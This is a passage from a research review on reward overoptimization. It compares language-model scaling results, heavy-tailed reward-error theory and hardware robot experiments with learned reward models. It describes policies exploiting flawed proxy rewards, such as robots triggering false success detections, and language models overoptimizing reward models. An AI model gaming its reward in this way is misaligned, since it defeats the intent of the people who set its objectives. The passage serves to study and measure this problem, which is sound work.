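This is the language-model finding most favorable to the budget argument. If a penalty does no more for the true reward than stopping early, then a robot whose training stops early because its operators run out of time may get the same benefit as it would from a penalty.

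An engineer who sets a penalty, however, can compare several strengths and keep the one with the highest true reward. A budget based on laboratory hours is unrelated to when the true reward peaks, so it could end the run when the robot has barely improved or after the true reward has started to fall.

The equivalence may also depend on the algorithm. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO already limits how much the policy can change in one update, and this limit seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain. How fast a policy changes may therefore matter as well as how far it moves from its starting point. A robot algorithm that makes large updates from a few episodes would lose that protection.

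Stopping before the gold score peaks doesn't prevent exploitation in the broad sense either, because the proxy score starts to diverge from the gold score well before then. At first, this gap was larger under PPO than under best-of-n.

In their experiments, language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, which is reassuring for anyone training robots with large policy networks. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks exploited a faulty traffic reward that smaller ones did not. Two model sizes are too few to establish a general rule, but a more capable policy does not always overoptimize sooner.

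### Selecting for errors

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount. This proxy ranks all answers correctly, so picking its top-scoring answer from a larger sample cannot lower the average true reward.

Suppose instead that the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an error that varies from answer to answer. Choosing a high U tends to select both a high V and a high X. If V and X are independent and follow Gaussian distributions, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

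Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The proxy then promises too much, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The number of samples determines how large the selected errors can get. A Gaussian error with standard deviation σ exceeds a large value t with a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2σ²). The largest of n errors should be near the value that one sample in n exceeds. Setting the probability to 1/n gives

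t ≈ σ√(2 log n).

An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, which makes extreme values more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors for which this probability is about exp(−t^θ). The tail is heavy when θ is below 1, and the largest of n errors then grows like (log n)^(1/θ). If the probability instead falls like t⁻³, the tail is even heavier and the largest error grows like the cube root of n.

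| Samples, n | Gaussian: √(2 log n) | Heavy tail with θ = ½: (log n)² | Heavier tail: cube root of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 21 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 4.1 | 73 | 17 |
| 60,000 | 4.7 | 121 | 39 |

The columns use different units, so only the growth within each column is meaningful. Cutting the budget from 5,000 samples to 100 reduces the largest error by about a quarter in the Gaussian case and by more than two thirds in both heavy-tailed cases. A small budget therefore protects much more when the reward model makes rare but enormous mistakes.

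#### Where an episode limit can work better than a KL penalty

A KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the proxy reward have heavy tails. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, by slightly raising the probability of extremely rare outcomes with extremely high scores.

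For example, suppose an error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion samples. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average error by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 samples, the average still rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. With a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

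The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training still has to find it. A robot limited to 100 episodes has about a one in ten million chance of encountering an event that has a one in a billion chance of occurring per episode. A limit on episodes can therefore protect the true reward from rare, isolated errors where a KL penalty would not. It provides much less protection against gradual exploits.

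#### What the errors of real reward models look like

Language reward models seem to produce scores with fairly light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, and used one of them to score 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores on the chat model's answers looked roughly Gaussian, and only one set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in the models' training data.

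This makes the decline that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They suggest that the errors in the earlier experiments were not independent of the true reward, so that answers with large errors tended to be bad. The reward models in those experiments may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

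Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this dependence can produce a peak even with Gaussian scores. They treat right and wrong answers as two groups, with average scores μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Suppose right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best of a few answers is then more likely to be right, but among many answers the highest score eventually belongs to a wrong one. The highest scores in the two groups draw level at about

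n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it takes about 3,000, so a budget of 100 would be small enough only in the second case. Yano and colleagues found that real reward models often did give wrong answers more variable scores. Before relying on a small budget, a robot engineer would have to measure how much the scores vary among the robot's successes and among its failures.

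Many robot rewards also have an upper limit. Robometer's success score can't exceed 1, and RoboReward's grades stop at 5. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. But the bound also removes much of the advantage that a small budget has under heavy tails. Once a robot has found a failure that scores close to 1, further episodes can't uncover a much larger error. A small budget then helps mainly by making the robot less likely to find such a failure.

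### Overoptimization without new samples

The same rise and fall appears in methods that collect no new samples during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that do not use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, takes a fixed set of answer pairs and adjusts the policy to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts, using three of these algorithms with seven penalty strengths each. They used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against those in the dataset.

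As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a parabola in d, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Many runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

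Preferences over a few answers can leave the policy's behavior on all other answers almost unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another has the opposite preference, and nobody has compared the third with anything. A policy that always chooses the third answer satisfies the training objective as well as one that splits its choices between the first two.

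These algorithms overoptimized without collecting any episodes during training, so their sample budget was zero if only new episodes count. Robots can also learn from stored episodes, and a limit on new episodes does not restrict that learning. The analogy is imperfect because a policy trained this way never tries an unfamiliar answer and has it scored. A robot that collects new episodes can discover an exploit, but it can also learn that a behavior is bad if the reward model gives it a low score.

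### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues also found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that point, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but they found no simple formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

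√min(log M, K).

The derivation uses a simplified problem in which a policy chooses among many answers with independent Gaussian rewards of standard deviation σ. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives a limit of σ√(2K). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes a similar limit from earlier work on best-of-n, on the order of √K.

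The number of comparisons sets a second limit on the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can do little better than choose the best of about 2pM answers, for a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a divergence of about log(pM). A smaller divergence leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization without raising the achievable gain.

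The tests of how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but √(log M) was a significantly better predictor for the larger proxies. The peak score therefore grows very slowly with M, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

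For robots, p may be the more important quantity. A general-purpose reward model can have a huge training set with very little data about the drawer, camera position and robot at hand. If the relevant part amounts to pM = 100 comparisons, the recommended divergence is about 4.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches with roughly 270 samples. A robot could therefore exceed what its reward model supports within an ordinary hardware budget. This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has measured p for a robot reward model and the theory covers a single choice, while a robot makes a long series of them.

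### How many samples the language-model studies used

Language-model studies use far more samples than robots can collect. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers per prompt for best-of-n, but they give no total for their PPO runs. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, about 1.05 million in total, and another 600,000 to build their comparisons. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, almost 29 million in total. The reinforcement learning runs with known counts, by Prime Intellect, Thinking Machines and others, used between about 12,800 and 320,000 answers.

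Comparing the totals exaggerates the difference between language models and robots, because best-of-n depends on the number of answers per prompt. Choosing the best of 100 attempts at one robot task corresponds to n = 100, however many prompts a language-model study covers. The total matters more in reinforcement learning, where what a model learns from one prompt can carry over to others. Even so, a language model may see each prompt only a few times, while a robot trained on one task spends every episode on it.

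### From text to robot control

KL divergence cannot replace an episode count as a measure of optimization in robot control. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare the amount of optimization even between their own two methods, because PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting any reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

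Small changes to a policy can also add up over many actions, because the divergence between two policies over an episode is the sum of their divergences at each action. Suppose a robot draws each movement from a Gaussian distribution, and training shifts the mean by a fifth of a standard deviation in one direction. This adds 0.02 nats per action, or 4 nats over 200 actions. Best-of-n needs about 150 samples to reach the same divergence. The shift might take the gripper to another drawer, or it might not change the outcome.

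The drawer experiments confirm that KL divergence from the starting policy can't identify exploitation on its own. Luo and colleagues found that policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy as policies trained on rewards that did not make wrong-drawer failures more common. With Robometer, correct and wrong drawer openings each rose by a little over ten percentage points. A curve of task success would still have been rising, so anyone watching for a peak would have missed the exploit.

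Robot reward models also differ in how their training data relates to the policy being optimized. Gao and colleagues trained each proxy on answers from the kind of language model they later optimized, labeled by the same gold model that later measured true reward. Luo and colleagues used Robometer and RoboReward as frozen, general-purpose models, without fitting them to the drawer policy's episodes. Such a model may be unreliable on a new scene from the first episode, so true reward could peak earlier than in the language-model experiments. It could also peak later if the robot's few possible outcomes are easier to judge than free text. We can't tell which from the language-model values of α and β.

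#### A curve for a simulated robot planner

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) provides the closest match to these curves in robot control. It studies a planner, which searches for good actions while the robot operates, rather than a policy that learns from episodes. At each control step, the planner adds random variation to the actions that a policy trained on demonstrations would take, producing 256 candidate plans of 20 steps each. A reward model trained on preferences scores the plans, and the robot executes the first action of their weighted average. The weights are proportional to exp(score/λ), so with a smaller λ the planner favors the highest-scoring plans more and optimizes the score more strongly.

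Bakshi and Bose planned with the simulator's true physics, so the planner couldn't exploit errors in predicting the robot's movements. Within each task, the true return lay close to a single curve when they plotted it against the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, searching harder lowered the true return from 480 to 262 when the planner used the learned reward, but raised it from 884 to 980 when it used the true reward.

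On a simulated drawer task, one person labeled 300 pairs of clips, and excluding ties, the labels matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Without any search, the demonstration policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs. With the gentlest search, the robot succeeded in all 20 runs, but with harder search (λ at 0.1 or below) it failed in all 20. More labels sometimes helped. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search slightly improved results on the drawer task, but it cut the true return on a plate-sliding task from 977 to 319.

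Their mathematics shows that as the planner searches harder, the expected true return of a plan drawn according to its weights rises as long as the learned and true returns are positively correlated among the plans it currently favors. The expected true return starts to fall when that correlation turns negative. A reward model can rank ordinary plans well and still rank these favored plans badly, so accuracy on held-out labels didn't predict which planners would fail.

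Long action sequences caused a separate problem. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and often chose movements that made the robot fall later. A falling curve in robot control can therefore have a cause other than reward exploitation, and only a comparison run with the true reward can distinguish between them.

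Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-n selection with a reward model trained on 500 synthetic comparisons. With 16 or more candidates, choosing the highest-scoring one did worse than executing a single noisy action. Sixteen is far fewer than the thousands of samples in the language-model studies and is within the sample budget of any hardware experiment. But all of these results come from simulation, and nobody appears to have published a comparable curve for a policy trained on a physical robot.

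The number of episodes can also understate how heavily a planner optimizes its reward. This planner scores 256 candidate plans at each of 150 control steps, or 38,400 plans in one attempt at opening the drawer. On a physical robot, a planner of this kind could overoptimize its reward within a single episode.

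## What learned rewards have done in training on physical robots

Direct evidence of how learned rewards affect real robots comes from policies trained on physical machines with those rewards, and there is little of it from before 2026. Simulations and language models provide only indirect evidence. Luo and colleagues, whose own policies trained in simulation, trace the use of learned success classifiers as rewards from Fu and colleagues' 2018 work on event-based control to vision-language success detectors in 2023. But according to Lee and colleagues, real arms mostly trained on human labels or handwritten formulas. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such formula, which detects a placed object by tracking colored pixels in part of the camera image.

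Only a gap between the proxy and the true reward that grows during training shows exploitation, because the two may already differ at the start. Hardware studies usually publish only the true success rate, so any sign that the gap grew has to come from other details.

Four studies give enough information to compare sample budgets. Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm using RoboReward. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reward model of the same name and compared it with RoboReward. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reward model that measures progress against one recorded demonstration. Gumbsch and colleagues used a general vision-language model as a success detector.

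| Study | Robot and task | Algorithm | Training budget | Episodes | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | WidowX: toy onto towel; drawer | DSRL | 6,000 steps per task | at least 86 | 20 trials |
| Liang and colleagues | Franka: bowl onto table | DSRL | 10,000 steps | at least 42 | 20 trials |
| Liang and colleagues | Franka: corn into pot, then lid onto pot | DSRL | 10,000 steps | at least 25 | 20 trials |
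| Liang and colleagues | SO-101: bread into oven; bowl onto plate | Implicit Q-learning | recorded data only | 75 and 105, all recorded beforehand | 20 trials |
| Yang and colleagues | AIRBOT Play: four tasks | DSRL | 30, 60 and 90 episodes | 30, 60 and 90 | 30 trials |
| Gumbsch and colleagues | Franka: lid onto pot | RLPD | about 3,000 steps | about 100 | success rate during training, 3 runs |

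The minimum episode counts are the number of steps divided by the longest permitted episode length, so a robot whose episodes often ended early completed more episodes than the minimum. Lee and colleagues also ran the starting policy 20 times to fill the training memory before reinforcement learning began.

Three of the four studies use DSRL (diffusion steering). The starting policy turns random noise into a movement, and DSRL leaves that policy unchanged while training a second, smaller policy to choose the noise. The trained robot can therefore make only movements that the starting policy could have produced with the right noise. This makes a bizarre new exploit unlikely, but training can easily find an exploit that the starting policy already performs.

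The method also makes many training updates from each episode. For the bowl task, Liang and colleagues list ten updates to the noise-choosing policy per training step. Each of those comes with four updates to the network that estimates future reward.

### Human, RoboReward and Gemini scores on one arm

Lee and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of learned and human rewards on a physical robot. They gave a WidowX arm two tasks new to both the policy and the reward model: moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. For each task, they ran DSRL three times from the same starting policy with the same settings. In one run, a person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure at the end of each episode. In another, the score came from the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward, and in the third it came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for reasoning about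 physical scenes.

| Reward used in training | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Since everything else was the same, each reward model's gap from the human row estimates how much its errors reduced success within this budget. RoboReward's gap was 25 points on one task and 10 on the other, or five and two trials out of 20, so chance could account for much of it. Gemini's gaps were 65 and 45 points. On the monkey task, a poor reward wasted almost the entire run even though training stopped after roughly a hundred episodes.

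A training run can be wasted without the policy exploiting the reward, and neither Gemini-trained policy ended up worse than the starting policy. Lee and colleagues show three of Gemini's mistakes. In one episode, the gripper missed the handle and slumped to the right of it, leaving the drawer shut, but Gemini gave the episode 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer and Gemini gave it a 2. Gemini also described the video of the shut drawer as showing the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box backward. Errors in both directions weaken the training signal much as random noise does.

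The third mistake is easier to exploit. The robot held the monkey above the towel without letting go, and Gemini again gave 5 out of 5. A robot can repeat this any number of times, and it passes through the same position on the way to every correct placement. If hovering already earns full marks, letting go of the toy can't raise the score. Lee and colleagues don't report whether the Gemini-trained policy hovered more often after training, or how Gemini's scores changed during the run, so we can't tell whether the gap grew.

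Their simulation experiments provide indirect evidence that the errors were there from the start. When they trained policies to convergence, reward models that were more accurate on a fixed set of held-out episodes produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The two reward models tested on the physical arm also ranked in the same order there as on a benchmark of recorded episodes. If most of the damage had come from rare errors that only a searching policy could find, accuracy on recorded episodes should have predicted policy performance less well. But the simulated result comes from three tasks and versions of one reward model, and the hardware result from two models.

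### Full marks for the wrong object

RoboReward did much worse in a cluttered scene. Liang and colleagues trained a Franka arm to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. The starting policy was π0, a general-purpose robot policy that follows written instructions, and it succeeded in 20% of trials. The reward model scored the robot's progress and ended the episode when it detected success. People only had to reset the scene. After 10,000 steps, or at most 45 minutes, the policy trained on Robometer succeeded in 85% of trials, and the one trained on the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward succeeded in 55%.

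Data in the appendix account for much of the difference. During training, RoboReward signaled 51 successes, 45 of them false. Robometer signaled 18, all of them correct. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was handling something other than the bowl. The rubric its developers used to check its training labels gives the lowest grade for handling the wrong object, so they did not intend this.

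The reward formula strengthened the incentive to trigger these false positives. Before success, the reward at each step was −1 plus the predicted progress, a number between 0 and 1. If predicted progress stays at 0.5, an episode that runs to the 240-step limit totals −120, ignoring discounting. If picking up a cup makes RoboReward end the episode after 80 steps, the total is about −40. The robot therefore gets a higher total by quickly grabbing any object that triggers a success than by working toward the bowl.

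The robot still got better at the task, with success rising from 20% to 55%, even though most of its declared successes were wrong. The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues showed the same mixture. Part of the gap between proxy and true reward clearly existed before any reinforcement learning, because π0 was already moving wrong objects. Whether the gap grew is unknown, because Liang and colleagues give only totals for the whole run, not when the false positives occurred or how often the final policy picked up the wrong object. The totals can't be used as success rates either, because a false detection reset the scene before the robot could go on to the bowl.

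A clearer failure occurred on a longer task, in which the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. When the reward model detected that the corn was in the pot, the instruction changed to the second stage. Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, but training with RoboReward left it at 20%. The starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the maximum score, so the instruction changed to the lid too early. After training, the robot still often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack.

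This is the common kind of exploit, which needs no search, and a budget that may have been as small as 25 episodes did not prevent it. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the corn missed the pot before training, so the robot may have learned to drop it carelessly, or it may have done so from the start and never learned to stop.

#### Why the same reward family did better on the WidowX

The budgets on the two arms were similar, so the number of episodes can't explain why RoboReward came close to a human labeler on one and made 45 false detections on the other. The Franka scene had more wrong objects to pick up, and the reward model was the smaller version. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to give a single score at the end of each episode, but Liang and colleagues also used its scores on the Franka to track progress and detect success during the episode.

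Checking for success repeatedly during an episode creates many more opportunities for a false positive. The robot on the bowl task executed eight steps at a time, so one check after each eight-step movement would make 30 checks in a full-length episode. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly declaring success, independently of the others, 79% of the episodes in which the robot didn't complete the task would end in a false success. Real errors are not independent, because neighboring frames look alike, but the number of episodes alone still doesn't show whether each one was scored once or many times.

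#### Training on recorded episodes only

Liang and colleagues trained policies for a small SO-101 arm purely from recordings. For putting bread in an oven, they had 30 successful and 45 failed episodes. For putting a red bowl on a blue plate, they had 20 successes and 15 failures, plus the same numbers for each of two other tasks in the same cluttered scene.

Liang and colleagues compared RoboReward, Robometer and a plain reward given only for success at the end of an episode. Averaged over the two tasks, Robometer's success rate was 2.4 times that of the best alternative. RoboReward did about as well as the plain success reward, and they attribute this partly to RoboReward giving high scores to poor episodes. As with language models trained on stored answers, limiting new episodes does not protect against such errors.

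#### Choosing among imagined futures

In a different experiment, the reward model reduced wrong-object errors without any policy training. Liang and colleagues used DreamZero, a world model that generates a short video of the future and the actions that should produce it. The task was to put a toy ice cream on a pink plate in a scene with plates of several colors. DreamZero alone usually chose the wrong plate and succeeded in two of ten trials. The success rate rose to 70% when DreamZero generated six candidate futures at each decision and the robot executed the one Robometer ranked highest.

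This is best-of-n sampling with n = 6, which by the best-of-n formula shifts the distribution of choices less than one nat from the policy's own. Each decision took about 28 seconds to compute and each attempt lasted about three minutes, so the robot made around six choices per attempt and Robometer ranked perhaps 36 futures. Bakshi and Bose's simulated results showed that even a light search can do harm if the reward model is poor. On the Franka, Robometer could apparently tell the plates apart. The policy also never changed, so any errors in Robometer's rankings could not accumulate from one attempt to the next.

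### Success after 30, 60 and 90 episodes

Most hardware studies compare a trained policy only with the starting one. Yang and colleagues tested theirs at three sample budgets, so their results come closest to an overoptimization curve from a physical robot. They used a two-armed AIRBOT Play robot on four tasks: opening a drawer, taking an eraser out of a box, passing a container from one arm to the other, and folding a shirt in three stages. The first 10 episodes of each run used random noise, and DSRL then steered π0 as in the Franka experiments.

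The reward model RARM compares short clips of the robot with clips from one successful demonstration and estimates the robot's progress from how far along the task the best-matching clip is. The robot receives a reward only if the match is close enough and the progress exceeds its previous best in that episode. It therefore can't collect more reward by staying in a promising position or repeating a step, as it could if it were rewarded for visual similarity.

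They compared this reward with Robometer and with a plain reward for success. The totals below count successes across all four tasks, with 30 trials per task.

| Training episodes | Success-only reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 of 120 | 19 of 120 | 19 of 120 |
| 30 | 32 | 37 | 54 |
| 60 | 49 | 48 | 78 |
| 90 | 64 | 54 | 102 |

Success did not fall from one budget to the next on any task under any of the three rewards. If these learned rewards have an overoptimization peak, the robots did not pass it within 90 episodes. The sample-budget argument predicts this result, but a reward without a peak would also produce it.

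Robometer led the success-only reward by five successes after 30 episodes, was level with it after 60 and trailed by ten after 90. A learned reward falling behind a correct one with more practice fits step 5 of the argument, that protection lasts only while episodes are scarce. A more ordinary explanation is that a robot rewarded only for complete success learns nothing until it happens to succeed, so it starts slowly and catches up later, whatever the other reward does.

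The problem is clearest in the container-passing task. Successes rose from 2 of 30 trials to 3, 4 and then 5 under Robometer, and from 2 to 5, 12 and then 14 under the success-only reward. Robometer's dense signal seems to have held the robot back, rather than merely providing no information. Yang and colleagues blame unreliable progress estimates. Partial progress is hard to judge in this task because the first arm must hold the container steady until the second has closed on it, and letting go slightly early ruins the attempt.

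The paper doesn't report Robometer's scores during these runs, so it is unclear why success stayed near 15%. Rising scores would mean the robot was learning to exploit the reward, and flat scores would mean it was failing to learn anything.

A comparison of two shirt-folding recordings shows a gap between reward and success before any training. Yang and colleagues applied one rule to several reward models, adding a point whenever estimated progress exceeded its earlier maximum. The failed fold earned 88% as many points as the successful one under Robometer and 50% as many under RARM. Without its check on how close the match was, RARM gave the failed fold 189% as many. This is only one pair of recordings, but a reward that is almost as high for failure as for success gives the robot little incentive to finish the job.

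Episode length also varied widely between tasks. The drawer episodes lasted at most 8.75 seconds and included seven decisions by the trained policy, while the shirt episodes lasted up to 50 seconds and included 40. Ninety episodes therefore amount to at most about 13 minutes of movement and 630 decisions for the drawer, or 75 minutes and 3,600 decisions for the shirt. With a dense reward, the longer task gives the policy many more chances to learn which errors increase its reward.

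### The same reward in simulation and on a robot

Step 4 of the argument is about a difference between simulation and hardware, so the best evidence would come from using the same reward in both. Gumbsch and colleagues seem to offer an example. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, take a video and an instruction and output 1 for success or 0 for failure.

In simulation, a robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Across five training runs, the detector's rewards rose, but the robot never completed the task. This is a clear case of reward exploitation, because all of the reward came from false positives, which increased as the policy trained.

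On a Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the same kind of detector produced a weaker but still useful policy. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20 percentage points below that of a policy whose detector had a better instruction. The policy with the better instruction did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Gumbsch and colleagues mention frequent false positives in the weaker run, but they plot only true success for the robot, so it is unclear whether the gap between detected and true success grew during those 100 episodes or stayed the same.

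There was severe exploitation in simulation and a mild loss on hardware. This is consistent with the argument, but several other things also differed between the two settings and could explain the result.

The simulated robot received a score at every step, for up to 100 scores per episode, while the physical robot, a Franka, received one at the end of each episode. A hundred full-length simulated episodes would therefore contain 10,000 chances to learn from a false positive, compared with 100 on the Franka. The Franka also used a different algorithm, RLPD, which draws half of each training batch from demonstrations. A person had labeled those demonstrations correctly, so training included correct rewards throughout.

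The lid task was also easier to judge. The robot held the lid from the start, whereas in the nut task it first had to find and grasp an object. The lid setup also covered only gripper positions within 10 centimeters of the target on each side and up to 10 centimeters above it. Even the true reward on the Franka was a stand-in, since it checked only whether the gripper had come within a few centimeters of a fixed position, not the lid itself.

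The detector also did worse than chance on the nut task. Gumbsch and colleagues tested it on clips from successful demonstrations before any policy training. It marked 5.3% of the unfinished clips as complete, but only 0.6% of the finished ones. At these rates, an unfinished attempt scores higher on average than a finished one, so the reward would not steer even a slow-learning policy toward completing the task. On a simulated task of moving a can, the same detector marked every finished clip as complete, along with 26.1% of the unfinished ones. Those rates would still favor success, although the policy trained with the detector struggled.

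When Gumbsch and colleagues used the detector in simulation as they had on the robot, giving one score at the end of each episode, the simulation results were closer to those on hardware. Training with the detector produced some success on some of the four simulated tasks, which included the nut, but much less than training with the true reward. Improving the instruction raised success by up to 40 points. The pattern was similar on the Franka, but the difference was smaller. Much of the apparent gap between simulation and hardware may therefore come from how often the robot received a score and how easy the task was.

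#### Better instructions before training

The improved instruction came from a procedure that Gumbsch and colleagues call Demo2Reward, which acts on errors that a reward model makes before the policy has trained at all. A second vision-language model sees a few demonstrations and examples of clips that the detector got wrong, and rewrites the instruction. It keeps a new version only if it scores better on

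TNR + 0.01 · TPR,

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the detector correctly rejects and TPR the share of finished clips that it correctly passes. Removing false positives therefore counts a hundred times as much as recognizing success.

For the can, 100 rounds of this lowered the detector's false-positive rate on the demonstration clips from 26.1% to zero, but also lowered the share of finished clips it passed from 100% to 68.8%. For the nut, false positives fell from 5.3% to zero and correct detections rose from 0.6% to 14.9%. Policies trained on the new instructions did better, even though the detector still missed most completed nuts. A rare reward that is almost always correct seems to be better for training than a frequent one that the robot can earn by failing.

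Since the rewriting happens before reinforcement learning, it can't deal with mistakes that appear only when the policy starts to behave differently. It still helped in simulation and on the Franka, which suggests that mistakes visible in ordinary recordings caused much of the damage in both settings. This weakens premise 1, that the policy first has to find the failures that score highly.

#### Robometer and RoboReward across settings

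Yang and colleagues also used Robometer both in simulation and on physical arms. In simulation, they trained policies from scratch for a million steps. On five long household tasks, the policies trained with Robometer succeeded in 48.8% of undisturbed trials, and those trained with RARM succeeded in 95.6%. On the physical arms after 90 episodes, the success rates were 45% with Robometer and 85% with RARM, calculated from the totals in the table above.

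The simulated runs were between 11 and 63 times as long as the hardware runs, counting steps and assuming full-length episodes. If longer training had mainly given policies more time to exploit Robometer, its disadvantage should have been much greater in simulation, but it was 47 points there and 40 on the robot. However, every learned reward in simulation came with a bonus for true success, which seriously weakens the comparison because it limits how much a policy can gain from exploiting the learned part. An operator also recorded success or failure after every hardware episode, but Yang and colleagues leave unclear whether that label counted toward the reward when a learned model was providing it. The tasks and algorithms also differed between simulation and hardware.

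RoboReward did better on a real robot than in simulation, but this may not mean that learned rewards are safer on hardware. It raised success from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80% on Lee and colleagues' WidowX, while Gumbsch and colleagues got no success with it on any of their four simulated tasks. However, RoboReward's training videos came from real robots, so a simulator's images are unfamiliar to it. The simulated tasks were also hard enough that even the true reward brought success to only 60–80% at its peak. RoboReward may have failed there because its scores were inaccurate from the first episode onward, not because the policy learned to exploit them.

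#### Learning from a random start

In most of these experiments, the policy could already do the task roughly before training began. In *SOLE-R1*, however, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) started their robots with random behavior and gave them no demonstrations or true rewards. Their reward model, also called SOLE-R1, is a vision-language model that writes out what has changed in the video and then estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. To prepare it for failures, they trained it partly on videos in which the robot wandered off course or appeared to undo its own work.

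Policies trained with rewards from SOLE-R1 learned 24 of 40 tasks across four simulators and a real robot. Other reward models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, led to success on fewer than 10. Schroeder and colleagues report that policies trained with such general-purpose models quickly found behavior that earned high scores because the models made mistakes in perception or reasoning. The totals combine simulated and physical tasks, so we can't tell from them whether policies exploited rewards less on the robot. Each hardware result also comes from a single training run, compared with three in simulation.

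A random start is a fairer test of premise 1 than steering a trained policy, because the robot has no existing habit of grabbing the wrong bowl for training to reinforce. It has to come across an exploit on its own, as the sample-budget argument assumes. The difficulty of doing so also depends on how the score becomes a reward. SOLE-R1 gives the robot the estimated progress, scaled and capped, as its reward at every step. Below the cap, a robot that waits for 100 steps at an estimated progress of 60 receives as much total reward as one that spends 75 steps at 80. The robot can therefore gain reward by lingering wherever the estimate is too high, whereas RARM's rule would reward the same position only once per episode.

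## Exploits the starting policy already commits

The starting policy already commits common exploits, so reinforcement learning can reinforce them from the first update. Premise 1, that a policy must first find its high-scoring failures, is therefore false for these exploits. How much more common they become depends on how the reward model scores them.

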